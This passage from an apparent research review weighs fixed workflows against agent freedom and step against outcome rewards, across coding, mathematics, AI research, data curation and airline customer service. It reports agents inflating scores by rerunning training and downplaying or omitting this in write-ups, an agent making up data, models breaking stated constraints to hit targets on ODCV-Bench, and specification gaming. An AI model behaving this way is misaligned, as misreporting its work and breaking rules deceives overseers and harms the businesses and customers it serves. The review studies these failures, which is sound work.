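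One of the 20 cases complicates this explanation. The only unconstrained agent moved code to new versions of Spark, a data-processing system, and used an open model that its team had fine-tuned. The other teams mostly used leading commercial models but still restricted them. The Spark agent worked in a sandbox, and automated tests checked its changes before they could take effect. Being able to check the result seems to have mattered more to this team than having the strongest model.

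Another possibility is that the tasks were routine. Many teams had turned an existing business process into steps for an agent. Under the weak form of the claim, limits on methods should do little to reduce capability in such work. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) provides some evidence from a repeatable software task, where two small harnesses were five to 28 times cheaper than five widely used ones and failed less often. However, the task still needed a shell, so the result supports using a simpler harness but not necessarily giving the agent fewer choices.

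The sample may also be skewed. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and industry events, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams belonged to late-stage or mature organisations, which may be more cautious than start-ups. The researchers also looked for systems that had reached a pilot or production. If many agents with fixed workflows failed earlier, the study would have missed them, so it can't show that workflows help agents succeed. The researchers caution against treating their percentages as lasting estimates of how common each practice is.

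These explanations are compatible, and the study can't separate them. But it does show that an agent can be worth deploying even if it has little freedom to choose its steps.

Some limits have loosened since the interviews. Claude Code, for example, no longer asks its users to approve most actions by default. According to *Harness as a Language* (2026), earlier frameworks for building agents helped developers hard-code a workflow, while more recent ones centre on a loop in which the model chooses what to do. The newer frameworks make it easier to give agents freedom, but a bank can still use one to build a fixed workflow. Pan and colleagues think frequent human checks could last as a deliberate design choice.

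### How a fixed pipeline beat freer agents

Software repair has a longer record, covering several generations of models. In 2024, many researchers were building agents that could explore a codebase freely. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether that freedom was necessary, and built a pipeline with three stages:

1. Find the fault. The model picks out suspicious files, then the relevant classes and functions, then the places to edit.
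2. Write repairs. The model writes 40 candidate patches for each bug.
3. Choose one. The model writes tests intended to reproduce the bug. The pipeline runs these and the project's existing tests, discards the patches that do worst, and submits the most common of those that remain.

Agentless is a fixed pipeline in which the model never decides what to do next. With GPT-4o, it fixed 96 of the 300 bugs (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, at an average cost of $0.70 per bug. The best open-source agent fixed 92, so the lead could be chance. Agentless did clearly better than SWE-agent, a well-known agent that chooses its own steps, which fixed 18% to 23% of the bugs depending on the model and cost $1.62 to $2.53 per bug. The best commercial product fixed 43%, and at least one of the commercial systems that beat Agentless was built on an earlier version of it.

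Xia and colleagues argued that the agents of the time became confused by the number of possible actions and built on their own mistakes, sometimes over 30 or 40 turns. The pipeline had another advantage besides its fixed order. Spreading the 40 patches over four guesses at the fault's location, instead of one, raised the number of fixes from 88 to 96. An agent without a fixed workflow could also make several attempts and choose among them.

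The pipeline's main weakness was that it carried early mistakes forward. Its candidates included the correct files for 82% of bugs after the first search, but the correct functions for only 58% and the correct edit locations for about 51%. *PatchPilot* (2025) points out that Agentless could not revise its diagnosis when the patches failed their tests. An agent without a fixed workflow can go back and search elsewhere if it notices that it is looking in the wrong place.

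OpenAI used Agentless to present the coding results of GPT-4o and o1, and the design remained in use after those models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a simplified version with fewer steps for finding the fault, which let the developers concentrate the model's training on writing patches.

### A simple loop at 97%

The leading entries on SWE-bench Verified now use much less structure. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent, which runs a model in a loop with access to a shell. The SWE-bench project describes this set-up as having no special structure. Vals AI has since stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are close to the maximum.

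The leaderboard can't show that the loop is the best design, because Vals AI uses it for nearly every model to compare them fairly. Tests of the same model in different harnesses are more informative. The table compares the loop with a harness from the model's own developer. The first three rows come from *From Question Answering to Task Completion* and the last two from Vals AI.

| Model | Simple loop | Developer's harness | Difference |
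|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | +10.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | +7.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | +2.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 76.4% | −6.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 85.8% | −2.8 points |

The advantage of the developer's harness disappears as the models improve. Part of this trend may come from the change of source, since the first three rows are developers' own results and developers had an incentive to choose favourable settings. In the last two rows, the loop also cost two to three times as much per task as the developer's harness. The developers' harnesses generally add tools and instructions, not a fixed sequence of steps, so the table is only indirect evidence about workflows.

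Evidence from older models fits the same trend. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five harnesses that all used GPT-4o on SWE-bench Lite. Together they solved 184 issues, but the best one solved 147, and all five solved the same 52. Some of this variation would appear even if one harness ran five times, but the harness clearly mattered for a model that often failed.

The harness still matters to some extent. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the harness, the test environments and the token limits. Because these changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the harness alone.

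### Detailed instructions for a wealth manager's assistant

In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) tested more directly how much guidance an agent needs for office work, by giving an agent running on GPT-4o two versions of the same 12 tasks. One briefly described the desired outcome, and the other added details such as the steps, the sources and the exact form of the output.

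In one task, the agent had to compare a client database with a legal deed and report any differences in what each beneficiary of a trust would receive. The brief instructions named the sources and asked for a spreadsheet. The detailed instructions listed five steps, told the agent to read local copies of the files and forbade it to download them again. The agent passed 25% of the grader's checks with the brief instructions and 75% with the detailed ones.

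| | Brief instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Checks passed | 24 of 49 | 34 of 49 |
| Average steps | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| Average cost | $0.137 | $0.124 |

The difference in completed tasks could be due to chance, but the agent passed more checks at slightly lower cost. The gain came entirely from nine tasks that mainly involved analysing data. On the three that required communication or coordination, the pass rate stayed at about 36%, because the agent often failed to send its messages or update other systems.

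This test did not isolate the effect of limiting the agent's methods. The detailed version supplied file paths, and with the brief version, the agent's most common problem was failing to reach the right data. In some runs, it then made the data up. The detailed instructions also described the columns and formats that the graders looked for, and the harness did not enforce the prescribed steps. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better information, as it did when researchers added scope statements to requests for Claude Code.

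*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) distinguishes between discovering a method and carrying out one supplied by someone else. Milsom's detailed tasks mostly tested the second ability, which may be more relevant to an employer who already has a good procedure.

### The same model in a pipeline and in an agent

In another comparison, agents free to choose their own steps did much better than a fixed workflow. Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, took the code behind five published studies and deliberately broke it in 130 ways. A repair counted only if the code ran and reproduced the original results.

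The researchers used the same model, Qwen3-Coder, in a fixed pipeline and in two free agents, OpenCode and Claude Code. The pipeline ran the broken script, sent the model the script and the error log, and then ran the model's revision, for up to five rounds. The best version of the pipeline also gave the model the published article and the supporting code. The free agents could inspect and edit the project's files and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes.

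| Type of error | Fixed pipeline | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a wrong file path | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Intermediate, such as a missing variable | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Structural, such as missing analysis code | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

Freedom helped most with the simplest errors, although the weak form of the claim suggests it should help most with the hardest. Claude Code's lead over the pipeline was 43 points on simple errors and 28 on structural ones. A likely reason is that fixing a file path is easy for an agent that can look through the folders but hard for a model that sees only preselected text. The pipeline restricted both the model's information and its choice of steps, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two restrictions.

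The agents also had more time, which may have helped. The harnesses differed in more than how much freedom they allowed, since Claude Code beat OpenCode by 13 to 15 points with the same model. Both agents could have read the correct outputs, but Shah and colleagues checked the logs and found that neither did before finishing its repairs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, did much better even in the pipeline. It repaired 72% of the simple errors and 79% of the intermediate ones with the shortest prompt, and 74% of the structural ones with the fullest prompt. These rates are close to those OpenCode achieved with Qwen3-Coder. The researchers didn't test Gemini as a free agent, so the results don't show whether a better model would benefit less from working outside the pipeline or just as much.

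### Do better models make workflows unnecessary?

The best recent evidence that they do comes from machine-learning engineering. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on past data-science competitions with the same model, hardware and time limit. It compared Malena, the paper's own agent, with four harnesses that impose more structure, for example by organising candidate solutions into a tree and choosing which to develop. Malena worked in a single long session and decided for itself what to try.

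With the model GLM 5.2, Malena performed well enough for a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four other harnesses. None of them significantly outperformed Malena with any leading model. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, the harness with the tree search did better on average, though the difference could be due to chance. We would expect this if structure mainly makes up for weak planning. According to the agents' records, Malena also carried out on its own much of the search that was built into the other harnesses.

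Malena's freedom raised its model costs because it kept rereading its growing history. These costs averaged $12.12 per run with GLM 5.2, compared with $1.95 for one rival system. The hardware for a 24-hour run cost more than the model in both cases, at $24 to $85. Brilliantov and colleagues also had more reason to tune Malena, their own agent, than the rival systems, although they fixed bugs in those systems and tried different settings for them.

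*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) found that a fixed rule can still help a strong model. A general agent did worse on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 than an agent built specially for it, even when the general agent used GPT-5.6 Sol. The general agent recovered part of the gap when a short script took over one decision, when to reset the environment. The script consistently applied a convention that was already in the agent's instructions but that the agent apparently didn't follow reliably.

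A workflow can therefore help by supplying a plan or by making the agent's behaviour predictable. Better models reduce the need for a plan. They may also reduce the need for predictability, depending on how easily someone can check the results. A software agent can run tests within minutes, but Pan and colleagues report that the insurance team learned of some errors only through financial losses or delays to patients' approvals.

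For that reason, software repair may be a poor guide to other work. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) analysed 43 agent benchmarks and found them heavily concentrated in computing and mathematical occupations, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management and 0.3% legal work.

Fixed workflows can also delay the benefit of better models. One team in the production study kept older models running because new ones broke its workflow. An agent without fixed steps might adapt more easily, but the team would still need to show that it was reliable. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than 1% of insurance approvals wrong, a team would have to check about 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). It would need to repeat this check after each major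 model change.

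## Novel solutions in mathematics, research and customer service

The insurance team could specify its agent's steps because people had followed them for years. Nobody can do that for an open problem in mathematics, because the steps to a solution are still unknown. If freedom over methods matters because agents find routes nobody foresaw, its value should be easiest to see on such problems.

### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

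On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts report progress on 372 of them. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

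According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The solutions cover 90 of the 500 problems that AI models ranked as the most important in mathematics. In 78 cases the model found a counterexample, a single instance that disproves a general claim. Most of the other solutions are general proofs, which usually require a longer argument.

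Each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly convert this to between $100 and $1,000. The model made about 11 attempts for every problem on which it made progress. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost between about $1,100 and $11,000, which is still cheap for an open problem.

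OpenAI did not also run the model with a prescribed method, so these results don't measure how much the freedom to choose its own method helped. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received for the rest. A developer could impose a loose workflow, such as trying small cases, then looking for a counterexample, then attempting a proof, but could not have written out the content of those steps for 234 unsolved problems. This argument, though not a measurement, supports the weak form of the claim about method limits.

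Freedom also far from guaranteed success. OpenAI published no progress on more than 3,600 of the problems (91%), although the model had the same freedom on them.

### Why a proof can come from anywhere

Take the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n$. It holds for $n = 0$, 1, 2 and so on up to 39. At $n = 40$ it fails, because

$$40^2 + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 \times 41.$$

Anyone can check this in a minute, and the answer is equally correct whether the person who found it tried every number in turn, used clever algebra or guessed.

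General proofs are harder to check by eye, so mathematicians increasingly write them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. In Lean, the counterexample looks like this:

```
theorem not_always_prime :
    ∃ n : ℕ, ¬ Nat.Prime (n^2 + n + 41) :=
  ⟨40, by norm_num⟩
```

The code before `:=` states the goal, which is to prove that $n^2 + n + 41$ is not prime for some whole number $n$. The rest is the method, which supplies the number 40 and tells Lean to do the arithmetic. Lean would accept any other valid proof of the same statement.

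This separation makes freedom valuable because the developer can keep the successes and discard the failures with almost no effort. If the model had instead produced a plausible proof for all 4,000 problems, and a mathematician needed 40 hours to check each one, the checking would have taken 160,000 hours, or about 80 working years. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, which a computer could check, but people still have to read the arguments for the rest.

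It also makes giving agents freedom fairly safe. A failed proof attempt doesn't delete anyone's files or spend anyone's money, and the main risk is that a wrong argument misleads its readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three a day after releasing them. Leech and colleagues count 14 more that needed repairs. In most other kinds of work, an agent's mistakes are harder to undo.

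Mathematics does limit method, however. Each step of a proof must follow logically from earlier ones, which is about as strict as a rule on method can be. This rule doesn't reduce an agent's ability to prove things, because an argument that breaks it isn't a proof. The agent only needs the freedom to choose among valid steps.

A precise goal can still be the wrong one. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone omits "greater than 2" when entering it in Lean, a model can give a correct but useless one-line disproof by pointing to the number 2. Someone therefore has to read the formal statement, but it is often only a few lines long, while the proof may run to thousands.

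OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* shows how the work can be divided. For these earlier results, from August 2026, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each result. The search for all ten used about $2,000 worth of tokens. The model had the most freedom during the search, where a mistake mattered least, and the strictest check, the Lean proof, came at the end.

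### Inventing a training method

Machine-learning research also has measurable results, such as whether a new training method raises a model's score. But each measurement takes hours on expensive chips, and repeating it gives a slightly different number.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents can invent such a method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on these chips, in a sandbox without internet access. Each agent had to beat a strong existing method with a new technique for improving a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

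After similar amounts of time, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure is 35% on a more generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably. Even Sol's small gain seems to have come from existing techniques.

The agents also used their freedom to make weak results look better. Both reran nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a high score. In the transcripts, both recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Repeating the check on a Lean proof would not help an agent in this way, because the result is the same every time.

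Besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble carrying out a good method even when they knew it. Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 also failed to match the original result when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. More freedom would not have helped any of these agents.

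The test covers one invention, and Epoch AI did not try a more restricted version of the agents. It shows only that agents given freedom can fail to produce anything new, not whether closer guidance would have helped them.

Agents have done well on research tasks where success can be measured more reliably. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how the AI system TTT-Discover improved on the best human versions of a small program for graphics chips by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task called its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The post contrasts this with Muon, a human invention from 2024 that came from original mathematical work and cut the time to train a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Finding an unforeseen method can produce similar gains to applying a familiar one unusually well, but only finding an unforeseen method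 depends on having much freedom in how to do the task.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise acknowledges that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify. It bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies of broader research. Companies still leave the broader judgments to people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, reports that AI systems propose and test ideas in some projects, while people set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

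### When a stricter procedure led to more variety

A June 2026 study of data curation, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, compared giving agents freedom with giving them guidance. Agents had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that answers questions about images. The harness fixed everything else, including the training procedure and the tests, and checked each selection for leaked test questions. An agent could make a selection, see the resulting score and try again, usually ten times.

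With open instructions that didn't tell it which method to use, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7 points, slightly more than two published methods by human experts, which scored 33.3 and 33.2. Training on the whole pool scored 37.1.

It did so with little originality, changing to a new kind of selection method in only 27% of its attempts. Once it found a method that worked, it mostly adjusted the details, for instance by taking a few hundred more examples from one source and fewer from another. Sometimes agents only changed the random seed, which alters the selection by chance. Luck alone can raise a score. In the study's baseline, random selections averaged 31.9 points, but the best of ten scored 32.5.

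The researchers then tried four kinds of guidance, with three sessions for each:

| Instructions to the agent | Average score | Best score | Attempts with a new kind of method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| Optional list of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Optional summaries of research papers | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Must justify every change with evidence | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
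| Must adapt a published method every time | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

Optional advice changed the agent's written plans more than its actions. The requirement to adapt a published method did limit how the agent could work, because it could no longer spend its turns on small adjustments. That requirement produced both the most variety and the best result.

The agent reached that result after several failures. It selected examples on which the model made large errors, because the model could learn the most from them, and then removed those with the very largest errors, which were probably garbled. This combination scored 34.9, while the two human methods scored 34.1 and 34.5 with ten times as much data.

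Some of the increase in variety follows from the rule itself, because an agent that must keep adapting published methods will change methods more often. The average score rose by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance with three sessions. The requirement to cite evidence lowered the average by 0.8 points, even though it made the agent's reasoning look much more disciplined. Each set of binding instructions also combined several requirements, so the researchers couldn't tell which ones mattered.

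The spread of the scores matters as well as their average. Scores under the adaptation rule had a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 0.3 under open instructions. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three sessions should be about 0.85 standard deviations above the average:

$$34.0 + 0.85 \times 0.8 \approx 34.7, \qquad 33.7 + 0.85 \times 0.3 \approx 34.0.$$

These are close to the best scores in the table. A researcher who can run several sessions and keep the best one should prefer the rule that makes outcomes more variable, provided they confirm its result on a fresh test. An airline can't keep only the best session, because it serves each customer once and is responsible for the worst outcome as well as the best.

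More attempts partly substituted for guidance. When the researchers allowed up to 50, the freely instructed agent's average kept rising, while the agent under the adaptation rule had found its best selection within the first ten.

### An upgrade that made a ticket changeable

Customer service is a harder test of novel solutions because the goal is less precise and other people bear the consequences. The best-known example comes from τ²-bench, the benchmark on which Yu and colleagues tested their automatic policy rules. Anthropic described the example in its November 2025 announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*.

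The model played an airline's service agent, and a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted different flights. The airline's policy says that agents may not change basic economy flights. It also says that any ticket, including basic economy, can move to another cabin as long as the flights stay the same. The benchmark expected the model to refuse. Opus 4.5 found another way:

1. It read both rules and noticed that the ban on changing flights applied to basic economy tickets, while the permission to change cabin applied to all tickets.
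2. It proposed upgrading the ticket to ordinary economy, with the customer paying the difference.
3. Once the ticket was in ordinary economy, the policy allowed a change of flights, so the model could give the customer what they wanted.

The benchmark scored this as a failure, but Anthropic called the solution legitimate and presented it as an example of creative problem solving. Anthropic also acknowledged that in other contexts, cleverly working around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking, which means satisfying the wording of a rule or objective in an unintended way.

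There is a good case that this was simply good service. The airline wrote both rules, and each step followed them. The customer paid for a better ticket and got what that ticket normally includes. A helpful human clerk might well suggest the same thing, and few passengers would call it a trick. The agent hid nothing, and the policy was its only guide to what the airline wanted.

The opposing case is that airlines earn money by charging more for flexible tickets, and letting travellers upgrade later reduces that income. Suppose a basic ticket costs £100 and an ordinary one £140, and 40 of every 100 travellers buy the ordinary ticket in case their plans change. The airline earns £1,600 from flexibility. If travellers learn that they can upgrade later for the same £40, they can all buy basic tickets, and perhaps only ten will need to upgrade, so the airline earns £400 instead. One clerk who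 spots this option costs the airline very little, but an agent that offers it to every customer effectively removes the restriction on basic tickets.

If the airline meant that nobody who buys a basic economy ticket may end up on different flights, its rule was a goal limit, and the agent pursued a forbidden goal. If it meant only that agents may not change a ticket's flights while it is basic economy, the rule was a method limit, and the agent found another method that was permitted. The wording suggests a method limit, but the benchmark's answer treats the rule as a goal limit.

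I find the case for good service stronger here, because the policy explicitly allows cabin changes on basic economy tickets. Somebody at the airline seems to have considered those customers and decided to let them upgrade. I would change my answer if the upgrade were free, or if the agent later moved the ticket back to basic economy and refunded the difference. The customer would then get flexibility without paying for it, and the only purpose of changing cabins would be to avoid the rule.

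Automatic rules would not necessarily prevent this workaround. A checker that looks at one action at a time would allow both steps, because the ticket is already in ordinary economy when the agent changes the flights. Rules about sequences, like those in *Sapien*, could forbid the combination, but only if whoever wrote them had thought of it. A rule about the outcome is easier to write and also covers workarounds that nobody has thought of yet. An example is "a ticket sold as basic economy keeps its original flights, whatever cabin it is in now."

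The airline could instead have the agent ask a supervisor the first time it finds an unfamiliar route. The supervisor's answer could then become a rule for every later customer. If 500 customers a year are in this position, one decision would replace 500 approval prompts. But the agent has to recognise that its route is unusual, and it may not do so if the route complies with every written rule.

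The case is one anecdote from a company promoting its product, so it can't show how often agents find such solutions or how often customers benefit. But it does show why capability cost is hard to measure. A benchmark that counts only the outcomes its designers expected will mark some good solutions as failures, and so tend to underestimate how much capability agents lose when their methods are restricted. Counting every outcome that satisfies the customer would tend to overestimate that loss, because some bad solutions would pass.

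### Breaking a stated rule to meet a target

Opus 4.5 stayed within the airline's written rules, but agents sometimes break such rules when that is the easiest way to succeed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung, Weiss and colleagues, December 2025) introduced ODCV-Bench, which measures how often they do. Each of its 40 scenarios has a multi-step task and a performance target that conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint.

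Each scenario has two versions. In one, the instructions tell the agent to achieve the result, which tests whether it will obey when it shouldn't. In the other, the agent is only under pressure to meet the target, so it commits any violation on its own initiative.

The 12 models broke constraints in between 1.3% and 71.4% of runs, and nine of them did so in 30% to 50%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the most capable models tested, had the highest rate, so greater ability didn't make models safer. When the researchers later asked the models to judge the same actions, they often classified them as unethical, so a failure to identify unethical actions does not explain the violations.

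Claude Opus 4.5, the model that found the route through the airline's policy, had the lowest violation rate at 1.3%, or about one run in 80 (40 scenarios in two versions). At least this model, then, can find unforeseen routes while rarely breaking rules, which suggests that developers may be able to reduce violations without giving up novel solutions. The wide range of rates among leading models also suggests that training has a large effect, and rewards that encourage shortcuts are one likely cause of the high rates.

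Every scenario contains a conflict that the researchers built in, so the percentages don't measure how often agents commit violations in ordinary work. If one real task in 1,000 contains such a conflict, an agent with a 40% violation rate will commit about four violations in 10,000 tasks. A company that gives its agents aggressive sales targets would probably see more conflicts, and one that uses them to summarise documents fewer.

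Newer evidence shows that the problem persists, but gives less exact rates. Both agents in Epoch AI's test knowingly inflated their scores. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its own safety documentation that Sol sometimes cheats. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. As its title says, Fable led in both speed and specification gaming (meeting the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose).

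The violations that Yu and colleagues counted on the airline tasks include cases where the agent misread a long document, so the violation rate can't be compared with the rates in ODCV-Bench. Overeager actions in coding are related to both kinds of violation but milder, since often no explicit rule forbids what the agent does when it exceeds its authority.

Rule-breaking also distorts comparisons between agents with and without limits. Suppose an agent meets its sales target in 90 of 100 tasks, but in 30 of those it breaks a rule that the company has written down but not built into the software. When the company enforces the rule in software, the agent meets the target in 65 tasks. Enforcement appears to reduce capability by 25 tasks, but only 60 of the original successes were acceptable to the company. The number of acceptable successes therefore rose by five, because in those tasks the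 agent found a permitted route once the forbidden one was closed.

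## Training on approved steps or on final results

Developers can limit an agent's methods through training as well as through its harness. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the behavior that earned high rewards.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, so the model can learn any method that achieves it. A step reward scores each step by whether a person or another model approves of it, so it limits how the model may pursue the task.

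*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) formally defines the difference between step-level and outcome feedback. If step $h$ of an attempt is worth $r_h$, step-level feedback reveals every $r_h$, while outcome feedback reveals only their sum. For example, if an attempt scores 3 out of 4, outcome feedback doesn't show where the point was lost.

### One fraction problem under both rewards

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, use a short problem to show how people can score steps. A fraction equals 2/5, and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is $x$, then

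$$\frac{x}{3x-7} = \frac{2}{5}, \quad \text{so} \quad 5x = 6x - 14 \quad \text{and} \quad x = 14.$$

The table shows how four possible answers would score.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| $5x = 2(3x-7)$, so $5x = 6x-14$, so $x = 14$ | 1 | Approves every step |
| $5x = 2(3x-7)$, so $5x = 6x-7$, so $x = 7$, which the model then doubles to get 14 | 1 | Rejects the second equation and the doubling |
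| $5x = 2(3x-7)$, so $5x = 6x-14$, so $x = -14$ | 0 | Rejects only the last step |
| Tries 2/5, 4/10, 6/15 and so on until 14/35 fits | 1 | Depends on the judge |

The second attempt contains two mistakes that cancel out, and an outcome reward would make both mistakes more likely. It would also discourage the good steps in the third attempt because the final answer was wrong. A step reward handles both cases better.

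The fourth attempt shows how a step reward could reduce capability. Trying fractions one by one is a valid method, but a judge who expects algebra might not approve of it. Lightman and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by showing the people who labelled steps the correct answer but no reference solution.

### Step labels that improved results

Lightman's team at OpenAI collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The team used these labels to train a reward model that estimated the probability that each step was right. The score of a whole solution was the product of these probabilities. A solution with four steps at 95% each scores 81%, but if one of those steps falls to 10%, the solution scores less than 9%.

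The team also trained a reward model on final answers alone. Each reward model then picked one solution per problem from a large set that the same language model had written. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this was an advantage of about 8% over training on final answers. On exam questions published too recently for the models to have seen them, the reward model trained on steps was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on final answers.

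Lightman and colleagues describe this as a negative alignment tax, since the method they consider safer also performed better. The main comparison was uneven because the reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, but step labels also did better in smaller tests that used identical solutions. Those tests suggest two reasons for the gain. Outcome labels worked better when right answers reached by bad reasoning no longer counted as successes, and labels that also located the mistake worked better still.

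The higher accuracy required a lot of labour because people had to read the steps, whereas a computer can check a final answer with almost no human effort. A 2022 study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues found that both kinds of feedback gave similar accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman's team thinks that study had too few step labels for the advantage to appear.

The result is also limited evidence about the effect of limiting a model's methods, because the team never used the step scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. That model could use any method, and the reward model only chose among its finished solutions. The experiment shows that checking steps helps to select good solutions, but it didn't test whether a model trained to take approved steps would produce more of them.

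### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards for right answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for following a simple output format, but put no limits on its reasoning. The researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model could discover.

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared the reward of each answer, $r_i$, with the rest:

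$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets $+1.7$ and each wrong one $-0.6$. Training then makes everything in the right answers more likely, including any useless or mistaken steps. Over many questions, the steps that tend to lead to right answers gain the most. But if all 16 answers are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question.

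Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model's reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its work and try alternatives, although training did not directly reward those habits.

DeepSeek tried step-level reward models early on and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises its reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether one is correct. Using a model to judge steps also invites reward hacking, and the model needs retraining. Reward hacking was a concern for final answers on reasoning tasks too, so DeepSeek checked those with fixed rules instead of learned reward models, for example by comparing a number with the known solution.

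DeepSeek later added one limit on how its model reasoned. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so when the company trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### Ranking solutions and training on them

OpenAI's experiment and DeepSeek's experience are compatible because they put different demands on a reward model. OpenAI's reward model only had to rank finished solutions, while DeepSeek needed a reward that would keep working as the model being trained adapted to it over 10,400 rounds of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million in total.

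Step scores can be good for choosing solutions and still be risky to train on. Suppose a reward model wrongly approves a certain bad step. If developers use its scores only to rank another model's solutions, they will sometimes pick one that contains the mistake, but the model writing the solutions won't make the mistake more often. If they train that model on the scores, every wrong approval makes the mistake more likely, and after thousands of rounds the model may make it constantly.

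To measure how much step rewards reduce a model's capability, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one rewarded for steps and one for results, with everything else equal. Neither team published such a comparison. Both worked mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. DeepSeek acknowledges that a reliable outcome reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

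### Scoring the steps of an agent

Outcome rewards provide little information about the individual steps of a long task. An agent that makes 50 tool calls and fails receives a single reward of zero, even if 49 of the calls were sensible. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) notes that such sparse rewards are often insufficient for agents that use tools.

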